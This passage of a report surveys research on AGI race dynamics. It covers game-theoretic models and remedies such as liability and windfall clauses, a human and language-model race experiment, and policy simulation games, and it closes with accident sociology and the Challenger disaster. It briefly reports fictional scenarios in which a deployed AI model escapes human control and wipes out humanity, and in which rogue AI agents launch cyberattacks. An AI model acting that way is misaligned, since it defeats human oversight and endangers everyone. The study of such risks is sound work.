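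V > (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p)

With I = 1, S = 0, p = 0.8 and D = 20, the players deploy once the prize reaches 1/0.8, or 1.25, but the leader breaks even only at (1 + 4)/0.8, or 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". At a prize of 4, the leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each player would rather lead despite the expected loss. Raising D to 100 leaves the deployment threshold at 1.25 but moves the break-even point to 26.25. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait even longer, until the prize reached 11.25 with D at 20, or 51.25 with D at 100.

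In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace. Waiting is then worth about 0, while in the AGI race it is worth −(1 − p)D. When the follower's payoff is 0, D stays in the equation, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The result therefore depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits.

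It also depends on both players being equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Tan considers a player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's, and attributes this argument to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Such a player has an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference between the two values of p. If it puts its own p at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, that reason is worth 0.05 × 20, or 1, which equals the entry cost, so the trigger falls to zero. With D at 100, a difference of one percentage point would be enough, so here a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. If the player instead put its rival's p at 0.9, it would wait until the prize reached 3.75, and would wait longer if D were higher.

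The result also depends on the assumptions that the players are equally exposed to the catastrophe and risk-neutral, that the follower gets almost nothing, and that one of them is certain to deploy. Tan also assumes that p rises with the time spent on safety research. If a given period of research yields a p of 0.8, doubling it yields 0.96, and the suicide region shrinks to between 1.04 and 1.88. But the trigger compares leading with following at a single moment, so it leaves out what both players would gain if both waited.

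### Remedies that change the payoffs

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses will not work because they do not change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a liability for the leader alone. The leader would hand over capital before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an account with an independent custodian, and would lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate. The liability does not cancel out because the follower does not face it. In the example, a liability of 20, equal to D, would raise the trigger from 1.25 to 6.25, the leader's original break-even point. A liability of 40, or 2D, would raise it to 11.25, the planner's figure.

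Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and therefore treats 2D as a target for disasters that people would survive and as a guide to the right direction for worse ones. The capital required may be less than 2D, because Tan's formula charges the liability only when the system proves unsafe, whereas in the written proposal an uncertified leader loses its capital whether or not anything goes wrong. For example, a certain loss of 8 would have the same effect on the trigger as a 20 percent chance of losing 40.

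The other remedy is to share the prize. In a "windfall clause", an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020, developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Tan's formula for the share that brings the trigger up to the planner's figure is

S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

In the example this is 4/9, so the follower would have to receive 44 percent of the prize. With D at 100, it would need 49 percent. At an equal split, nobody would pay the entry cost, because a follower would get the same share without paying it. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because too much delay would do less harm than a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds prize-sharing to the race that Armstrong and colleagues described. There, a guaranteed share makes losing less bad, which has much the same effect as lower enmity.

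Both remedies need enforcement, and no authority can enforce them between countries. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. An intermediary would match developers who could benefit from sharing data or computing power, and charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting faster progress. It would spend the fees on alignment research, which would raise p and lower the break-even point towards the trigger.

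Kapelko notes that the scheme could fail because research on alignment can also make systems more capable. If the overlap is too large, the fees speed up the race they were supposed to make safer. Under the formulas, the suicide region is also hard to eliminate when the follower's share is small. If that share is 10 percent and the other numbers stay as in the example, p has to reach 99.4 percent before the region disappears. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists for any p below 100 percent.

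Tan also argues that a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and might prompt action, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise the players' estimate of D, which has no effect on the trigger, and a player that thinks it is the safer one would hurry. The incident would help only if it led governments to impose liability or prize-sharing. This argument assumes that the incident does not change p, the players' confidence. If p also fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the trigger would rise from 1.25 to 2 and the break-even point from 6.25 to 22. The players would become more cautious, but by much less than the danger warranted.

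### When restraint is stable

The loss from a catastrophe plays a much larger role in a model from the research organisation RAND. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both incur a loss c.

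Against a rival that holds back, acceleration therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings the cost c. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | Hold back | 6 | 3 |
| c = 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
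| c = 3 | Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| c = 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, each country does best to match its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A high enough cost makes cooperation possible, but each country still needs reason to believe that the other will cooperate.

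The last column shows why this result differs from Tan's. If the rival accelerates, both countries lose c whatever the first country does, so c cancels out, as before, and accelerating is better by 2 at either value of c. A shared catastrophe can deter a country only when its own restraint would help avert it, as it would if the rival held back. That case does not arise in Tan's model, because a player who waits always ends up following a rival who deploys.

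Tan attributes the difference to the fact that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and expect their rival to continue. That expectation may be accurate, but it is an assumption, and an agreement could change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. Both firms racing at full speed can be an equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. In another equilibrium, firms with equal capability pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. Restraint is therefore possible after a race has begun, though it may not be if the firms wait too long.

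Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and give them some return on their investment in the meantime. In one version, each country keeps the same pace throughout. With a cost of 1 and the other numbers as before, restraint is stable if the interim return from joint restraint exceeds the return from accelerating alone by at least 0.11 when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and by at least 1 when the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In another version, both countries hold back until one of them cheats, after which both accelerate for good. The threat of acceleration deters cheating only if each country can detect it, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

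Repeating the game does not always help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models the United States and China as players who can also sabotage each other. When the game is played once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring more growth. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make matters worse. But Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation, once the countries account for risks that build up over time.

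### More firms, more resources

Commercial races usually have more than two players, and their resources may be limited. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

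The number of firms also affects whether they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving it turns negative, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm "whether they're in the market or not", as quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. A firm that expects its rivals to go ahead may as well try to win. The reasoning is the same as in Tan's suicide region, but here it applies only when there are enough firms in the market.

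The critical size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they also make it safer, because firms that expect to gain from AGI can put more into protecting that gain. In a market above the critical size, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few firms and improve it when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

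Other measures change what firms expect of each other. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer pace, its rivals' best response is to slow down too. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules relieve the pressure on each to sacrifice safety.

Extra competitors do not always increase risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there is a second competitor, but further players make the group less reckless. This is compatible with the finding that extra competitors increase risk, because the models describe different choices. Polborn's players choose how close to go to a shared danger, while in the other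 model new firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Predicting whether a merger would reduce risk requires knowing which model fits the industry better.

### What rivals know about each other

Distrust affects a race partly through uncertainty about how strong the other side is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revisits the question that Armstrong and colleagues asked about knowledge, but in its model the state with the highest score no longer wins for certain. The leader's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on "decisiveness", which measures how much a small lead improves the odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 62 percent when it is 5 and 88 percent when it is 20. High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a little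 corner-cutting then gives a large advantage.

When states know each other's capabilities, those far apart in capability compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one can be careful with little risk of being overtaken. Those that are close cut safety drastically, because either could overtake the other. Secrecy removes both effects, but it leads a state that thinks it is weak to take large risks, even if its rival is no stronger.

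Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous below that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when luck matters a lot, and high near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. Openness would therefore be safer early on, and secrecy safer near the end. Tan makes a similar argument about monitoring. A leader who can see that its rival is years behind has time for safety work, but a rival who can see that the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

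Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases.

| Case | What the rivals knew | Gap between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet missiles, late 1950s | Little; the US overestimated Soviet strength | Large, as the US believed | Rapid US build-up |
| Space race after Sputnik | Soviet success was public | Small | The US hurried its own satellite |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Little; the programme was secret | Small | No race with rivals |
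| States without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Capabilities were public | Large | Most did not try to catch up |

In the missile case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up, but it sped up instead. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, but Khrushchev's unsupported boast only alarmed them.

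The cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are a weak test of the model. Building many missiles differs from cutting corners on safety. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty also received technology in return and faced retaliation if they cheated, so the gap in strength was not their only reason for restraint.

Distrust can also take the form of hostility, which Emery-Xu and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues, call enmity. In every version of their model, greater enmity reduces safety or leaves it unchanged. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, also distinguishes between states by how hostile they are to each other. When they are moderately hostile,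 the state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Hostility does more damage when the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, such as through its own tests. Each state then bears the consequences of its rival's carelessness and gets less benefit from its own care. If enmity is 0.9 and both sides contribute equally to the danger, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose 45 percent less safety than they would if only the winner's care mattered. Even a state that is more concerned about disasters than its rival will lower its safety when the rival cuts corners.

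These results and the case that Abraham and colleagues make for verification concern different information, so they may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Confirming that a country is keeping its promise to hold back gives its rival a reason to do the same, but revealing that the two countries are almost level may prompt them to race faster. Verification would work best if it could confirm restraint without revealing how close the countries are, which may be difficult when the same evidence, such as the use of computing power, bears on both.

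### What race models can and cannot show

Race models can show that a bad outcome does not require bad or foolish people. A developer who sincerely fears a catastrophe may still race, and may ask for rules that would bind it too. The models can also show which beliefs matter most. The players in Tan's model respond differently to the same danger than those in Abraham and colleagues' model, mainly because they differ in what they expect a rival to do if they hold back.

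The models assume that safety measures slow development, so they cannot show how much competition reduces safety in practice. Abraham and colleagues point out that hasty development might cause minor accidents and provoke a public backlash, reducing the advantage of speed. A country that lets others go first might also learn from their efforts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma more directly, arguing that those who defend this model may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing may not be in a country's own interest, even if it ignores the harm to others.

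Observed behaviour rarely shows which model is right. Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of catastrophe, which is consistent with the cancellation effect. But they would also have accelerated if their leaders thought the risk was small, or if the rewards exceeded the risks, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The response to a warning shot would be more informative. If the warning shot raised the shared cost from 1 to 3 in the RAND example, restraint would become stable, while nothing would change in Tan's basic model. Even then, a pause after the incident could have other causes, such as a new law.

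The models also simplify the organisations involved. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that steers its companies, and most other models treat each company as a single player. The Tempe crash involved engineers, managers and a distracted operator with different incentives, and a model with one decision-maker per company cannot represent such conflicts. The models usually reduce technical failure to a single probability, so that a system is either safe or causes a disaster, with no chance for anyone to notice a fault, withdraw the system and repair it. They therefore help explain why a race might produce more unsafe systems, but are of very little use for judging whether companies and governments could contain the failures that follow.

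## Experiments and simulation games on racing

Race models predict what players would do if they understood the payoffs and acted on them. To see what players actually do, researchers have put people, and more recently AI systems, into simplified races. In one online experiment, researchers paid pairs of strangers to race each other, and language models have since played the same game. Officials and experts have also acted out AI races in longer exercises led by a moderator.

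### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also split four units of money in proportion to their speed, and choosing Safe cost one unit. Two Safe players therefore earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

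From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the money from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

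The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who never changed their choice could expect these earnings, in units:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player limited to Safe and Unsafe does best by matching the rival, as in the higher-cost version of RAND's model. Both players do far better if they both choose Safe than if they both choose Unsafe.

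Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. To measure that taste, they first had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

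The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's 10 percent group, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which a simple comparison shows is significantly more than in either of the other groups. However, the researchers recruited this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was no longer significant. There is therefore only weak evidence that the size of the risk affected people's choices.

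### What went with Unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. This analysis was exploratory. It can suggest explanations, but researchers who try many comparisons are more likely to find one that looks meaningful by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For people who had just played Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65 percent of the time. If there were no association, one at least this strong would appear in about two of every thousand such experiments.

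Players chose Unsafe less often when they were ahead, but the evidence is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a lead of one step would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 percent. This analysis adjusted for each person's first-round choice and gave a p-value of 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. Without that adjustment, the chance would fall to 44 percent, with a p-value of 0.113. The two estimates are nearly the same, and neither is precise.

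The pattern also depended on what had happened in the previous round. Among people who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. In the simpler analyses, which assumed that position had the same effect after every kind of round, being ahead did not reduce Unsafe play. One possible reason is that Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders included many who habitually played Unsafe. The paper's title, which says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, makes a much stronger claim than these results support.

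In the preregistered analysis of risk preferences, which included a separate baseline rate of Unsafe play for each pair, the coefficient for the opponent's last move fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying of opponents may therefore reflect pairs in which both people played Unsafe often throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as effects of one move on the next.

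They nevertheless recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. The experiment cannot show that this would work, because everyone in it had a rival. To find out whether competition made people less careful, researchers would need a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, or with a smaller prize for finishing first.

### Four simple strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population in which everyone follows one of four strategies.

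| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copy the opponent's last move |

Members of the population tend to imitate those who earn more, and occasionally one switches strategy at random. When imitation depends strongly on earnings, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent.

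Always Safe does badly because an opponent who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10 percent risk, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of the 59 from playing Safe throughout.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90 percent because it avoids the danger of winning. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It loses the race but keeps about 17 units for certain, whereas two players who both choose Unsafe throughout can expect about 7 each.

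With strong imitation, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. People actually played Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. To fit these rates more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation depend only weakly on earnings and make random switching more common. The fitted model reproduces the broad contrast between the 10 percent group and the others. But they chose the model's strategies after seeing how people had played, so this agreement is weak evidence that people used those strategies.

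### Why a private setback is a different problem

The most important difference between this game and the race models is who gets hurt when something goes wrong. In the experiment, a setback hurt only a winner who had taken the risk, so players could avoid it by playing Safe or by losing. A catastrophe from advanced AI could hurt every developer, including those who held back. Tan's cancellation effect, in which a worse catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing, depends on this shared harm. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tan's prediction, or RAND's prediction that restraint can be stable if the shared harm is large enough. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would come much closer to testing them.

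The participants also differ from the people who run AI laboratories. They made decisions alone, with a two-minute limit and a £2 prize, and could not talk to their rival. A company's board has advisers, legal duties and a reputation to protect, but also investors who may want a quick release, and it is hard to say whether these would make it more or less cautious overall. Participants could also see their rival's progress and past moves after every round, which real competitors often cannot. At most, the experiment suggests that people may respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when caution would protect their earnings.

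### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models play the game. The team included both researchers behind the human experiment. The main comparison covered seven models: two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, spread over the same three risk levels.

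Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also responded to risk in different ways. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over whole races, though the figures for people leave out the first round:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
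|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern is extreme compared with people's choices, but a model can differ from people because it plays better. Opus 5's choices fit the payoffs well, since Unsafe play is advantageous at 10 percent risk and ruinous at 90 percent.

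GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did overall, but its moves followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues predicted each next move from the state of the race, the opponent's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 percent, but it chose Unsafe only 22 percent of the time.

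The human participants and the models differed most in how varied their play was. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, and the human participants produced all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's fell into three. Some of this difference is to be expected, because sixty records of one model are more like one person playing repeatedly than like sixty people, and a model that plays its own copy faces less varied opponents.

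It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed comprehension test on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They also replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q and presented the same game through several stories. The story affected the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. The Qwen results are a reason for caution in interpreting the choices of the seven models in the main comparison, though those models may have understood the game much better.

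Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players increased. These results are weak evidence on whether more firms make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

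### If AI advises the racers

Intelligence agencies are already exploring this kind of advice. Smith and VanderVeen's *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* describes war games that the CIA developed with In-Q-Tel, a technology investment firm that serves the agency. People play alongside or against characters run by language models, and in some games AI assistants help them make decisions.

A model's advice may depend heavily on how the request is worded. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company executive's attitude to risk. Changing that description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An executive who wants to hurry could get a recommendation to hurry and then treat it as an independent opinion.

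If rival companies consulted the same model, a flaw in its judgement could push them all towards the same mistake at once. Shared advice could equally help them if the model favoured restraint, as GPT-5 nano mostly did. The experiment does not directly show either effect, because the models made the decisions themselves and nobody could overrule them. Most of the models were also small, inexpensive versions, and a choice labelled Safe in this game does not measure how safely a model behaves elsewhere.

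### Games with officials and experts

Simulation games are much less controlled than experiments, but they offer richer situations and more relevant players. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to AGI, players typically form four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

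*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 simulation games about AI races between September 2020 and July 2024. Races made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached agreements, but some then broke them. No team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns.

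TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. When human-level AI was close, no team put any of that turn's resources into safety research. The moderator warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

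The teams' choices are more informative than the ending because, as TIME notes, the rules reflect the designers' views that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, moderated the game in Paris and hoped players would leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things can go wrong. The people who summarised the 43 games had also run them, so their expectations may have influenced both what happened and what they remembered.

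The absence of any safety delay in the 43 games is harder to attribute to the rules alone, since players could have chosen to wait. But the games put no lives at risk, and teams that waited would have missed much of the fun. Players may also have deployed risky systems out of curiosity about what would happen. The games are therefore poor evidence that a real government or company would never delay.

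RAND runs shorter exercises in which participants advise the US president during an AI crisis. Girven, writing for RAND in October 2025, reported that it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year, with each run lasting about two hours. RAND has since run "hundreds" of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario that begins with intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has built what it considers AGI and asks for government support. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with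 China. This pattern fits the race models, in which the choice to race depends on what players think winning is worth and how they expect a rival to respond. It does not show that participants' beliefs caused their recommendations, since someone who already distrusts China may be drawn to both the belief in a lasting advantage and the aggressive response.

Another RAND scenario starts with a technical failure, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. A government that mistook a malfunction for a Chinese attack could provoke an international confrontation. The exercise shows how a technical failure might feed distrust between rivals, but the scenario's writers supplied the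 failure, and the exercise cannot show how likely such a mistake is.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset, and the officials had to rely on the company's own account of the risks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government could no longer solve the problem through its influence over the first developer. The players had relevant experience of government but faced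 no political consequences for their choices.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that White House officials began planning in 2022 for the possible arrival of AGI. In Situation Room exercises, representatives of several departments played out American and Chinese moves against each other to see how a race might develop. These players were much closer to the real decisions than anyone in the published studies, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

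## Lessons from accidents in other industries

Accident inquiries can show how an organisation changes over years of working under pressure, which experiments and games cannot do because they last a few hours. Investigators of a lost spacecraft or a damaged reactor could demand internal memos, test results and testimony, and sociologists have used that material to explain why competent people kept running systems that were about to fail.

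### Three explanations of disaster

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but coupled loosely enough that people usually have time to correct mistakes. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later several small failures will combine to cause a serious accident. Perrow called this a "normal" accident because it results from how the system is built, even if it is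 rare.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, described a different process in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen the warning signs for years and discussed them openly, but each time a damaged shuttle came home safely, the damage looked more normal. Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance".

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, describes how organisations "drift into failure". An organisation short of time or money makes a small saving, and nothing goes wrong. People then compare the next saving with the new practice instead of the original one, and over the years the organisation moves towards the limits of safe operation.

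Perrow's kind of accident could happen in a plant's first week, without any competition or bad habits. Vaughan's account applies where there has been a history of warnings, because it concerns how people interpret evidence. Dekker's describes how practices change under pressure, and there may be no clear warning to misread. To prevent accidents, Perrow would simplify a system, slow it down or abandon it, and he distrusted extra safeguards because they add complexity. Vaughan's account supports having outsiders re-examine what insiders have come to accept, and Dekker's supports checking current practice against the original safety margin.

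Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw mainly on Vaughan and Dekker. They identify four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure:** schedules and competition make safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
- **False assurance from past success:** people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
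- **Structural secrecy:** the division of labour and the reporting lines keep safety information from people who need it, even if nobody means to hide it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight:** regulators come to trust the companies they regulate and stop checking for themselves.

### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed. These seals were rubber O-rings that were meant to keep hot gas inside the rocket.

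The designers of the space shuttle's boosters expected no hot gas to reach the rings that sealed the joints. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one ring. According to the Challenger commission, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, reacted to such damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. By March 1984 they predicted a loss of at most 0.090 inches. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum possible under a newer model, and the shuttle kept flying.

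NASA's reporting rules made the problem easier to overlook. Preflight reviews followed up only anomalies outside the range of earlier experience, so damage seen on earlier flights no longer stood out. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette".

NASA also faced heavy production pressure. It planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Challenger commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. Many contract employees at the launch site had worked 72 hours a week or more.

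On the evening before the launch, the forecast for lift-off was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "put on his management hat". The company then recommended launching.

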